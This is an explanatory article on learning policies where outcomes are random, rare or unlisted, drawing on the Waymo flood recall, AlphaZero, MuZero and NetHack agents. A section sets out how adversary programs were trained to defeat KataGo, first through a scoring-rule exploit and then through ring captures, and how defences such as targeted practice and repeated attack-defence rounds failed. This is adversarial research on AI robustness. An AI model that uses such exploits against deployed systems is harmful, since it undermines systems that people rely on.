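# Learning Policies for Random, Open-Ended Environments with Rare Events

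## Random outcomes and open-ended events: what they change in a decision problem

A policy is a rule that picks an action in each situation. A thermostat's policy is short enough to write on a card, but programs that play Go or drive taxis follow policies far too large to write by hand. These policies are usually neural networks that take in what the program observes and output an action. Researchers train many of these networks by reinforcement learning, in which the program (called the "agent") acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. This method has produced players stronger than any human at several games. It works less well when chance affects the outcome of an action, when the most important outcomes are very rare, and above all when nobody can list in advance what may happen.

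When a Go program's opponent plays a legal move that the program has never encountered in that position, the rules still determine what the move does. A stone goes down on an empty point, any stones it has fully surrounded come off the board, and the turn passes. The program may evaluate the new position incorrectly, but it can compute exactly which positions can follow.

On 20 April 2026 an empty robotaxi belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, came to a flooded road in San Antonio, Texas. According to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026), the car detected the water and slowed down but kept going, and the flood carried it into Salado Creek. Nobody was hurt. According to filings with the US road-safety regulator cited in ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo recalls its fleet of robotaxis*, Waymo's vehicles could recognise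 standing water on higher-speed roads and slow down, but might still keep going. Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that Waymo paused its service there that November because several cars could not get through flooded streets and blocked traffic.

Go has a closed event space, meaning that known rules fix every event that can occur. The event space of a public road is open because no finite list covers the kinds of event that can occur there. For example, there are no known rules for what can happen after a car enters moving water.

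### The Markov decision process

The usual mathematical model of a problem like this is the Markov decision process, which came out of operations research in the 1950s. It has four parts:

- a set of states, the situations the agent can be in;
- a set of actions available in each state;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s;
- a reward, a number that the agent receives for each transition.

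"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the agent got there. An episode is one complete run, such as a game or a trip. The return is the sum of the rewards in one episode, and the expected return of a policy is its average return, with each possible episode weighted by its probability. Solving the problem means finding the policy with the highest expected return. (For tasks with no natural end, researchers usually shrink later rewards by a constant factor per step so that the sum stays finite. The example below does not need this.)

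Here is a taxi trip with three states: dry road, water ahead, and trip over. The numbers are invented.

| State | Action | What follows | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road | drive | trip over, on time | 0.99 | 10 |
| Dry road | drive | water ahead | 0.01 | 0 |
| Water ahead | turn back | trip over, late | 1 | 4 |
| Water ahead | drive through | trip over, on time | 0.9 | 10 |
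| Water ahead | drive through | trip over, car lost | 0.1 | −200 |

The solution starts with the last decision, which is made at the water. Turning back there is worth 4, and driving through is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−200) = −11. So the best policy turns back, and its expected return from the start of the trip is 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 4 = 9.94. A policy that always drives through has an expected return of 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−11) = 9.79. The difference is only 0.15 on a trip worth about 10, even though always driving through loses a car on an average of one trip in a thousand.

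Anyone who has the table can calculate this sum without driving. A reinforcement learner normally does not have the table, so it must estimate the last two columns, or the expected returns that follow from them, by acting and observing the results. It can practise the decision at the water only once in a hundred trips.

### Randomness, rarity and openness

People often use "unpredictable" for three different properties of an environment.

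An environment is stochastic if the same action in the same state can lead to different outcomes, each with some probability. Backgammon is stochastic because players roll dice, but its rules are known and every possible roll can be listed in advance. Randomness alone requires a learner to average over more episodes.

A rare event is one with a small probability, such as a royal flush, which occurs on average once in 649,740 five-card poker deals. A player who has never held one still knows that it exists, how likely it is and what it beats, because all of this follows from the composition of the deck. A learner that knows only its own past hands is much worse off, but in principle it can be given more hands, or a program can deal it royal flushes on purpose.

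Openness differs in kind from randomness because an event missing from the model has no row in the table, rather than a row with a small probability. Computation on the table therefore cannot produce the event. The policy still acts when such an event occurs. A neural network turns any camera image into some action, so a car that meets a fallen power line will do whatever the network has learned to do for similar images.

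The San Antonio flood falls somewhere between a rare event and an open-ended one. The car detected the water and slowed, so its software had something like the state "water ahead". The failure was in the rows below. The reported facts fit at least two explanations. The system may have had no adequate model of what deep or moving water does to a car, or it may have had one and estimated that this water was shallow. Much of the open-endedness of roads probably comes from things with familiar labels but unfamiliar consequences, and only some of it from objects nobody has ever seen.

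Decision theorists made a similar distinction long before there were learned policies. The statistician Leonard Savage built the axioms behind Bayesian decision theory, in which a rational person gives every possible state of the world a probability, updates the probabilities on new evidence and picks the act with the highest expected utility. He thought the theory fit only for a "small world". *Ambiguity aversion, modern Bayesianism and small worlds* adopts a definition of a small world as one in which the decision maker has foreseen and evaluated every possible surprise beforehand. Savage illustrated the idea with the proverb "look before you leap", meaning that the person considers every contingency now and decides once. The opposite proverb is "cross that bridge when you come to it". Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, points out that Savage called it "preposterous"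 to apply the theory outside a small world, but that later Bayesians applied it everywhere.

Savage conceded that hardly anything qualifies as a small world. In a passage that his son reprints in the essay *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), he wrote that planning a picnic this way is beyond human power, and so is playing chess. Chess has too many continuations to work through, though they all follow from the rules, while a picnic has no rules that generate everything that could happen. *Psychological AI*, an article on algorithms modelled on human psychology, uses the term more loosely and counts a world as small whenever the set of future states and consequences is perfectly known, whether or not anyone could work through them all. This looser definition is what "closed event space" means here. It is the useful one for learning because a chess or Go program can generate any position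 and practise playing from it, even though it cannot examine every position in advance.

People do reduce large worlds to small ones, and Savage thought his theory could be used only this way, though he had no rule for deciding what to leave out. Waymo's interim response to the flood was a reduction of this kind. According to ConsumerAffairs, the company tightened weather restrictions and revised its maps to keep cars away from flood-prone places. These changes make the cars less likely to encounter floodwater without improving their ability to handle it.

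In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, a study of business profits, the economist Frank Knight (1921) argued that a firm does not need to foresee individual events if it knows all the possible outcomes and the probability of each. Over many ventures the losses average out and become a fixed cost like rent. SUERF's *Radical uncertainty* quotes the passage in which Knight reserved the word "risk" for uncertainty measurable in this way, which he thought so unlike the unmeasurable kind that it hardly counted as uncertainty. In his terms the royal flush is a risk, however rare, and so is the taxi trip as long as the table is right.

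Knight also offered an explanation of how people cope with unmeasurable uncertainty. He wrote that objects are practically infinite in variety, but that this variety comes from different combinations of a limited number of properties, which behave in fairly constant ways. People therefore don't need a complete list of kinds of things, because they can group things by whichever shared property matters for the purpose at hand. Machine-learning researchers hope for something similar from generalisation. A policy that has learned about water, speed and loss of grip should be able to handle a flooded highway it has never seen. Knight's account also suggests where this hope may fail. The recalled cars responded to water by slowing, but on a fast road slowing was not enough.

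The more recent "big world hypothesis" of the reinforcement-learning researchers Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton holds that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, which could not represent the best policy even with infinite data, according to a summary by Amii (2023), a machine-intelligence institute in Alberta. More data makes up for the rarity of events, but on this hypothesis it does not make up for the agent's limited capacity. In the Sequoia Capital interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton argues that no single agent can model the whole world because it contains many other agents, each with its own mind. Any policy is then a severe approximation, and the agent does best to keep adjusting it to the part of the world it is currently in. Sutton adds that a simulator, by contrast, is a small world generated by a small program.

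The interviewer objected that the newest self-driving companies train mostly in simulation and that this seems to work. Javed did not deny this, but answered that engineers have to notice where the simulator differs from real driving and fix it by hand. He would rather have the agent fix it from its own experience. This claim is weaker than the slogan suggests, since it concerns who updates the model and how fast. The two men have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning, and they were speaking to investors.

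*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the hypothesis by placing the agent inside its environment. Its example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells that change by a simple local rule and can carry out any computation. An agent that runs on a patch of this grid is always smaller than the grid, however much capacity it gains. The paper proves that the agent's situation is equivalent to a partially observable Markov decision process with infinitely many states. It then defines an objective, "interactivity", under which any agent that stops learning does worse than it could. The proof about size applies to any agent that is part of its world. The result about learning is less relevant to a taxi, because interactivity rewards continual adaptation by design and a taxi's passengers have other objectives.

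*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts the hypothesis that the world will stay too big with the "platonic representation hypothesis", which holds that large models trained on different data converge on the same underlying picture of reality. If the platonic hypothesis is right, training in a rich enough learned simulator should eventually capture whatever process generates events on real roads, and a policy trained there should work outside the simulator without further learning. Whether it is right remains an open empirical question.

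Bigness and openness are separate properties of an environment. Go is a big world by Amii's definition because no network can store the best move for every position. A Go program can make up for this by searching ahead from the current position, since the rules specify exactly what each move leads to. A self-driving car can also search ahead, but only through its own model of the road, so the search will never reach an event that the model leaves out.

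### How long a rare event stays out of sight

Openness aside, if a single kind of event occurs with probability p in each episode, independently of other episodes, the chance of not meeting it in n episodes is (1 − p)^n. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so this chance is about e^(−np), which depends only on np, the expected number of occurrences.

With p at one in a million:

| Episodes (n) | Expected occurrences (np) | Chance of never meeting the event |
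|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 90.5 per cent |
| 1 million | 1 | 36.8 per cent |
| 3 million | 3 | 5.0 per cent |

The middle row surprises many people. A learner that has run a million episodes still has better than a one-in-three chance of never having met a one-in-a-million event. The bottom row, read backwards, is the basis of a well-known rule of thumb: after n episodes without a failure, one can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. (The same arithmetic governs how many miles a fleet must drive to demonstrate its safety, which the section on Waymo's crash record takes up.)

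In each episode, the learner can choose to be careful, which always returns 1.00, or quick, which returns 1.01 unless it fails. Failure has a probability of one in a million and loses a large amount L. The expected return of being quick is therefore very close to 1.01 − L/1,000,000.

If L is 5,000, that comes to 1.005. Being quick is the better policy by the standard definition, so a learner that maximises expected return is working correctly when it chooses to be quick, despite the disasters. In expected return, a million gains of a cent each outweigh one loss of 5,000. Someone who disagrees with that weighting has to change the objective, for instance to CVaR (conditional value at risk), which averages over only the worst fraction of cases.

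If L is 50,000, the expected return of the quick action falls to 0.96, and careful is better. But a learner that tries the quick action 100,000 times has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure. In that case it has received 1.01 every time, compared with 1.00 for careful, so it picks quick. Its record would be identical if L were 5,000 or if the failure did not exist. A run without failures puts an upper limit on how probable the failure can be, but gives no information about how bad it is.

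A learner that does meet a failure can also misjudge the quick action. About one learner in eleven will meet exactly one failure in its 100,000 tries. With L at 5,000, its average for the quick action drops to about 0.96, and it gives up the better action. The true value is 1.005, and no record of this length can match it, because the average is 1.01 with no failure, 0.96 with one and 0.91 with two. These errors cancel across many learners, but a company that trains and deploys one policy has only one learner's estimate to rely on.

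All of this assumes that the learner has only its own samples. Someone who knows that the failure is possible, and has even rough estimates of p and L, can add the failure to the model and compare the two actions immediately.

### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

Real hazards come in many kinds, most of them rare. If there are a thousand kinds, each with a probability of one in a million per episode, about 368 of them will on average not have appeared after a million episodes. Each of these is very unlikely, but together they have a probability of 368 in a million, so roughly one episode in 2,700 will bring a new kind of hazard. The total probability of the kinds not yet observed is called the unseen mass.

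The unseen mass is easy to compute in the example because the number of kinds is given. In an open event space that number is unknown, but the unseen mass can still be estimated by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed this method while breaking the Enigma cipher during the Second World War.

A kind with probability p appears exactly once in n observations with probability n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1). Summing this over all kinds gives the expected number of kinds seen once, and dividing by n leaves the sum of p × (1 − p)^(n−1). That sum is the expected unseen mass after n − 1 observations, because each term multiplies a kind's probability by the chance that it has not yet appeared. In the example with a thousand kinds, about 368 will have appeared exactly once after a million episodes, and dividing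 368 by a million gives the correct unseen mass.

Suppose a fleet operator has logged 10,000 hazards, and 300 of them are the only one of their kind in the log. The Good–Turing estimate is 300/10,000, or 3 per cent, so about one in every 33 further hazards should be of a kind not in the log. If the fleet meets a hazard every 1,000 miles, it should meet a new kind about every 33,000 miles.

The figure depends on how the operator sorts the log. If the operator files "flooded underpass" and "flooded creek crossing" separately, each may be the only event of its kind, but neither is if both are filed under "flood". Knight's remark that people regroup things according to their purpose applies here. The right purpose is to group two hazards together when the same response is safe for both, but the operator may learn only afterwards that the response was not safe for both. The estimate also doesn't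 cover what the new kinds will be or how much harm they will do.

The most demanding assumption behind the estimate of the unseen mass is that observations are independent draws from an unchanging world. Storms violate independence because many cars can report the same event. If forty cars report one flood on the same afternoon, the log contains forty sightings of that kind of event, even though there was only one flood and it might easily have fallen outside the period. Such repeated reports reduce the number of kinds seen exactly once, which makes the estimate too low.

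The world also changes, partly because of the operator's own decisions. Waymo began service in San Antonio in February 2026, Texas Public Radio reports, and had two cars in floodwater there in April. A log from Phoenix, however long, samples only what happens in Phoenix. Changes to the policy matter too, since a car that starts using faster roads or driving in heavier rain faces a different distribution of hazards from the one that produced the log. An operator who expands the service because the estimate is low enough therefore changes the quantity that was estimated.

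## Go, backgammon and 2048: learning when the rules are complete

Because the rules of Go are complete, a program can generate all its own practice positions. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) this way, from the rules alone. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, credits AlphaZero with first showing that one program design could be both general and strong. Although AlphaZero itself is no longer current, its training method is still in use.

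### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero's neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability p for each legal move and a value v, which estimates the result of the game from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win). Its parameters start out random, so both outputs are meaningless before training.

Before each move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many continuations of the current position. At each step, the search favours moves that have a high p, that have led to good positions, or that it has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a position outside the tree, the network evaluates it, and the search includes this value in the running average of each move that led there. At the end, the search converts the number of times it tried each move into a new set of probabilities, π.

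These new probabilities are usually better than the network's own. Suppose the network gives a strong move a probability of only 5 per cent, but the positions that follow it look good, so 500 out of 1,000 simulations go through it. Then π for that move is 50 per cent.

AlphaZero chooses moves for both players in this way, which is called self-play. When the game ends, the rules give the result z: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss

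(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises values that were far from the actual result. The second is smallest when p matches π, so it trains the network to predict what the search would have chosen. The last term keeps the parameters small. The updated network then plays the next games, where it gives the search a better starting point and so produces better training targets. The process can start from random play because even random games end, and the rules determine who won.

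*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate games and 64 newer ones to train its network. Training took 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each, or about 2.9 billion samples. In Go, AlphaZero overtook its predecessor AlphaGo Lee after eight hours. Once fully trained, it won 60 of 100 games against a later predecessor, a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days.

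Little of this would carry over to driving. The search needs an exact simulator, because an error in one predicted position would spread to every position predicted after it. The program also has to lose an enormous number of games, which only takes computing time. And it practises on positions from its own games, which match the ones it will face later only if its later opponents play in roughly the same way, as strong opponents mostly do.

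### Averaging over chance

Go has no randomness, but the method needs only one change to handle random events. 2048 is a single-player puzzle on a 4 × 4 grid of numbered tiles. On each move, the player slides all the tiles in one direction. Two equal tiles that meet merge into their sum, which is added to the player's score. The game then adds a tile on a random empty cell, which is a 2 with 90% probability and a 4 otherwise (Guei, 2022, *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048*). The game ends when no slide is possible.

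Here is a full board late in a game:

```
 16     4     4     2
 32    64    16     2
  8   128    32    64
256    16     8    16
```

Sliding left or right merges the two 4s, scores 8 points and leaves one empty cell. After a left slide, the empty cell is in the top right corner, next to two 2s. A new 2 can merge with either of them, but a new 4 blocks the board and ends the game. After a right slide, the empty cell is in the top left corner. The new tile gets stuck there, but the game goes on because the two 2s at the right edge can still merge. The zero below follows from the rules. The other estimates of further points are invented stand-ins for a network's output.

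| Slide | Points now | New tile | Probability | Further points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | 8 | 2 | 0.9 | 200 |
| left | 8 | 4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| right | 8 | 2 | 0.9 | 190 |
| right | 8 | 4 | 0.1 | 180 |

Sliding left is worth 8 + 0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 0 = 188 points, and sliding right is worth 8 + 0.9 × 190 + 0.1 × 180 = 197, so right is better. If the search used only the more likely tile, left would score 208 and right 198. It would then choose left, which loses the game one time in ten.

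The board after the slide but before the new tile appears is called an afterstate. In the search tree, an afterstate is a chance node, where the program averages over outcomes. Chance nodes alternate with decision nodes, where the program looks for the best move.

The computation needed for full averaging grows quickly. With ten empty cells, there are 20 possible new tiles after each of up to four slides, so looking three turns ahead involves about 512,000 continuations. Programs in the AlphaZero family therefore sample an outcome at each chance node according to its probability. This works well for a tile that appears one time in ten, since a thousand simulations will include about a hundred such tiles. But a thousand simulations would almost always miss an outcome with a probability of one in a million, even if the rules listed it. The search would then depend on the network's value for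 the afterstate, whose accuracy depends on how well the network was trained on that outcome.

### Learning the dice

DeepMind then developed MuZero, which is not given the rules. Introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), it learns a model of how the game responds to moves and uses that model to search. MuZero matched AlphaZero's superhuman level in Go, chess and shogi, but its model was deterministic, with only one continuation for each sequence of moves.

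*Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains how such a model can mislead a search when outcomes are random. The model's prediction for one move is correct on average, but its prediction for a second move can be wrong because the player in the training data chose that move after seeing the random outcome. On the board above, recorded games contain a second move after "left" only if the new tile was a 2, since a 4 ended the game. A model trained only on those records would value "left, then anything" at about 208 points, and searching deeper would make the program more confident in the worse move. The paper also found that MuZero did surprisingly well on random tasks, partly because its learned move probabilities steered the search away from some misleading branches. It also notes that chance nodes add branches, which makes the search shallower.

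Stochastic MuZero adds chance nodes to the learned model by splitting each transition into a deterministic step from state to afterstate and a random step from afterstate to next state (Antonoglou, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2022, *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model*). In a blog post with the same title, Schrittwieser (2022) describes how the program learns the random step without being given a description of the dice or tiles. During training, a second network (an encoder) takes what happened after the move as input and assigns it one of a fixed set of codes. The model learns to predict the probability of each code from the afterstate, and to predict the next state from the afterstate and the code. During planning, the outcome of a move isn't available to encode, so the program draws codes from the predicted probabilities.

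In backgammon, the model ended up using 21 codes, the number of distinct rolls of two dice. In Go, it put all the probability on a single code, so it had in effect learned that Go is deterministic.

In Go, Stochastic MuZero played as well as MuZero. Schrittwieser reports that in backgammon it beat the Grandmaster setting of GNUbg, an established program, while searching far fewer positions than the several million GNUbg examines per move. In 2048 it did much better than MuZero and outscored the best earlier programs, which had been given the rules.

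Guei's program, which had the rules and averaged over possible tiles exactly, later took the lead in 2048 with an average of 625,377 points, which Guei gives as the highest of any learning-based program at the time. Part of the improvement came from encouraging exploration, which researchers had thought unnecessary because the game's random tiles already exposed a learner to enough variety. Guei set the learner's initial values too high, so that untried positions looked attractive until it had visited them, and the results improved significantly. The program made a 32,768 tile in 72 per cent of games, but a 65,536 tile in only 0.02 per cent.

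The method can therefore handle randomness as long as the outcomes can be enumerated and each one comes up often enough. Backgammon meets both conditions. Its least likely rolls are the doubles, at one in 36 each, and the chance of not seeing a particular double in 1,000 rolls is less than one in a trillion. Stochastic MuZero does not need to be given the list of outcomes, but they must appear in its experience. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) still uses this approach, with a more efficient descendant called Stochastic Gumbel AlphaZero.

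### A weak player that beats KataGo

Superhuman programs can be beaten even in Go, which has complete rules, no chance and billions of practice positions. KataGo, an open-source Go program released in 2019, learns by self-play much as AlphaZero did and is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program, called an adversary, solely to beat KataGo.

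The adversary is trained much like AlphaZero, but it plays against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself. It learns only from its own moves because it is being trained to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. When its tree search reaches one of KataGo's turns, it uses KataGo's network to get the reply. The researchers let it query the network on any position but not see the network's parameters. A new adversary would lose every game to a strong opponent and learn little, so training began against early, weak versions of KataGo without search. Each time the adversary won often enough, it moved on to a stronger version or one that searched more.

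The first adversary won by exploiting the scoring rules. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the computer rules KataGo used, an area containing stray enemy stones does not count as territory unless its owner captures them. The adversary left such stones in KataGo's areas. KataGo passed in a position any human would call winning, and the adversary then passed and won on the count. This worked in 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search. After the researchers barred KataGo from passing while the result could still change, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

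They repeated the attack on the repaired program, and the second adversary found a weakness in how KataGo plays Go. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones around some of the adversary's own, then surrounds the ring. A human player would see the danger and save the group. KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the adversary captures the whole ring.

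This "cyclic" adversary won all 1,048 of its games when KataGo played without search. It won 95.7 per cent when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which makes KataGo much stronger than the best humans. At ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72 per cent. That figure comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 58 to 84 per cent, but even at the low end, more search did not remove the weakness.

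Training the cyclic adversary took 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. The adversary plays Go so badly that it loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied its games and learned to use its attack without computer help. He won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving the program nine free stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would beat practically anyone.

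The attack on KataGo is relevant to rare events because it exposed failures that already existed, even though it was deliberate and a flood in a robotaxi's path is not. Every position in these games was legal and could have come up in KataGo's training. They probably didn't because both sides in self-play share the same network. If that network misjudges a threatened ring as safe, neither side will try to capture it, and the games that would correct the mistake hardly ever occur. Enthusiasts and professionals had also used KataGo for years, but Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited the weakness before.

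An event is rare only relative to some distribution of situations. Captured rings were rare in KataGo's self-play but appeared in almost every game against the adversary, although the rules were the same. By the 3/n rule, a million self-play games without such a loss would have given an upper bound of about three per million games on its rate in self-play, but no bound on its rate against the next opponent.

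### Trying to repair it

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, and it lost all 50 games against a May 2023 network that used only light search. But after further training against the repaired networks, the adversary won 47 per cent of games against that network when it searched 4,096 positions per move, still by capturing rings but in a slightly different way.

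In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence on later networks and tried two more. In one, they alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, training KataGo against each new adversary and then training the adversary against the improved KataGo. In the other, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn to judge whether a group is safe using a local test that fails on large groups. A transformer can relate distant points directly.

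New attacks beat all of them:

| Defence | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on cyclic positions, network of December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same with newer attacks added, network of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The December 2023 network, searching 512 positions per move, also lost 91 per cent of games to an attack that doesn't involve rings. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, relying on a recapture that the rule against repeating a position forbids. KataGo had trained under that rule, and one of its network's inputs marks the moves that the rule prohibits.

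The transformer result is evidence against the idea that convolutional networks are the cause, and Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely one. They leave open whether a much deeper transformer would do better.

After the nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries, and one fresh adversary won 81 per cent of games at 512 positions per move but only 4 per cent at 4,096. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as training against them. But the program did not learn the general idea. To a person, the various rings are nearly the same and equally easy to defend against, and a beginner can learn the point from a short explanation. KataGo needed separate practice for each variation, so knowing the complete rules was not enough for it to generalise.

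Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually cover the variations, if someone finds a more efficient way to produce them. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents instead of a single copy, or using methods designed to find a strategy no opponent can exploit. The latter have beaten professionals at poker and scaled to Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, but the team did not test them in Go.

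## NetHack and games changed without warning: learning when events are not listed

NetHack, a text-based dungeon game from the 1980s, allows many more kinds of action than Go, where a player can only place a stone or pass. A NetHack player can eat a dead monster, zap a wand, pray, or write a word on the floor that frightens weaker attackers away. *MiniHack the Planet* (2021) explains that to win, the player has to descend through more than 50 levels, take the Amulet of Yendor, and escape with it through five difficult final levels. People often need years to win for the first time, even with a wiki to consult.

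NetHack generates a new dungeon for each game, and chance affects events such as the outcome of an attack. It contains hundreds of kinds of monsters and objects with different behaviour, according to *Dungeons and Data* (2022). Players see only what they have explored, and some facts change from one game to the next. In Kommersant's *«Открытый код — то, что остается после закрытого ИИ»* ("Open code is what remains after closed AI"), Vladislav Kurenkov of the Russian research institute AIRI gives the example of a blue potion that heals in one game and poisons in another. Death is permanent, so a player who dies starts over in a new dungeon.

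NetHack has a closed event space, because its source code determines everything that can happen. But a learner's games cover only a small part of it. With 400 kinds of monsters and objects, there would be almost 80,000 pairs that might interact, and most would rarely occur.

*The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues, 2020) presents NetHack as a test for reinforcement learning. A program receives the map, the messages and the character's condition, and returns an action. The game runs fast, so a learner can gather a lot of experience with little computation. The paper's learner, which earned a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, succeeded only in the early stages of the game.

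### The 2021 NetHack Challenge

The following year, learned programs competed against hand-written ones at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) describes the competition's design. Programs could use all 113 keyboard actions, and the starting character varied from strong fighters such as the Valkyrie to weak ones such as the Tourist. In the final round, each submission played 4,096 games. The organisers ranked entries by the number of games won, then by median score.

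Nobody won a game, so median score decided the ranking. Hand-written bots took the top three places. The winner, AutoAscend, had a median of 5,300 points, nearly three times that of the best entry in the neural track, which combined a neural network for fighting with hand-written rules for almost everything else. Humans averaged 6.98 million points across 20,000 winning games.

AutoAscend's programmers wrote what players already know into the bot. It ate fresh corpses that were safe to eat, turned to stored rations when it was hungry, and prayed when it was about to faint, but at most once every 500 turns. It could also interrupt one routine for another, switching from exploring to fighting when a monster appeared and from fighting to healing in an emergency. A learner that starts from nothing has to discover all this from the score. Kakao Brain's team, which had the best entry trained from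 scratch, trained each of its networks for 10 billion steps and used separate networks for five difficult roles.

Even so, in 32 per cent of the best hand-written bot's games, the character had fainted from hunger when the game ended. Ranking programs by their median score probably contributed to this. A program could raise its median by getting its weaker characters to a modest score, but not by doing even better in its best games. Several entries therefore stayed near the top of the dungeon, where monsters are less dangerous but food runs out. The median also did not show how well AutoAscend could do with a good start. One in 20 of its Valkyries scored more than 30,000.

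Starvation is hard to learn from because the death comes long after the mistake. Kurenkov says it is the second most common cause of death among his group's bots, and that the bots failed to secure food several thousand turns before they died. By the time a bot starves, it has taken thousands of other actions that could equally be to blame.

### What has changed since

Most recent results use a measure from *BALROG* (2024), a collection of games for testing language models. It is based on the deepest dungeon level and the highest experience level that a program reached. For each of the two, the measure gives the percentage of human players who went on to win after getting that far, and the higher percentage is the score. A score of 20 per cent means that a fifth of those human players won, not that the program wins a fifth of its games. A program can raise its score by rushing downstairs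 with a character too weak to survive on the deeper levels.

On this measure, BALROG's *NetHack Learning Environment* page lists an average of 1.57 per cent for o1-preview, the best of the early language models. The best released game by GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, reached 20.61 per cent. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) got further with the older GPT-5.6 by keeping a complete log of what the model had seen and done, which the model could search by writing code. It played five games in a row on the same seed, the number that fixes a game's random outcomes.

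| Program | Score | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 1.57% | average of 5 games |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.61% | best of 5 games |
| GPT-5.6 with full log, first game only | 25.66% | best of 10 games |
| GPT-5.6 with full log, five games on one seed | 40.8% | best game in 10 series |

The averages are lower than the records. The best game in a series of five averaged 24.5 per cent with the log and 13.5 per cent without it, so the log helped. But some of what it stored may have been the layout of that particular dungeon, which would not help in a new one.

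*Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues, 2026) combined language models with hand-written routines like AutoAscend's. It gave 14 models, none as recent as Astra, a library of 78 skills such as exploring a level or fighting at close range. A skill carries out many keystrokes and returns control when it finishes or when something unexpected happens, such as a loss of health. Average progression rose from 0.69 per cent with single keystrokes to 1.98 per cent with skills. Skills also sped up reinforcement learning. Averaged over two small language models, the gain in depth reached was 7.2 times as large after training with skills as after training with single keystrokes.

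Cupiał and colleagues accept that no practical skill library can anticipate every situation, so they also tested models that could use both skills and keystrokes. These scored 1.88 per cent, about the same as with skills alone, but cost $1.36 a game to run instead of $0.59. When the researchers removed a group of skills, the scores of models that could fall back on keystrokes generally fell less. Keystrokes therefore offer a modest defence against unlisted events, but only if the model can tell that a skill no longer suits the situation and can think of something better.

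The best figure for reinforcement learning without a language model comes from Kurenkov, who says that a learned agent overtook AutoAscend for the first time in September 2026, with 17 per cent progress against 8. However, he names no paper and warns that groups have measured such figures on different dungeons. He adds that networks trained to copy 100,000 of AutoAscend's games stop improving before they match AutoAscend. One likely reason is that a network's small mistakes lead to situations that AutoAscend never got into, so the recorded games contain no examples of what to do there.

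Kurenkov also said that no system had won the game. But Kenny (2026), in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, reports that GPT-6 Astra won on 21 September, playing a dwarven Valkyrie on a public server for 37,140 turns. Kenny links to the server's record and believes this was the first win by a language-model agent. Astra wrote the software it played through and could consult the game's source code. It won on its third attempt, which is consistent with a true win rate anywhere from about 1 per cent to more than 80 per cent.

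Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026), in *Beating the frontier on NetHack*, say that the wins so far have depended on lucky seeds and easy characters. Their software-testing company, Antithesis, claims that its own search finds a winning path within five minutes on nearly 80 per cent of seeds. If so, much of the game's difficulty comes from having only one life. The search can try many paths on a seed before finding one that wins, and that path is a list of moves that works for one set of random outcomes. A policy playing a new dungeon has to choose each move without knowing those outcomes in advance.

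Kurenkov says that language models mostly die on the first few levels. In Kenny's experience, a model can explain a danger well but fail to act on that explanation when the danger appears.

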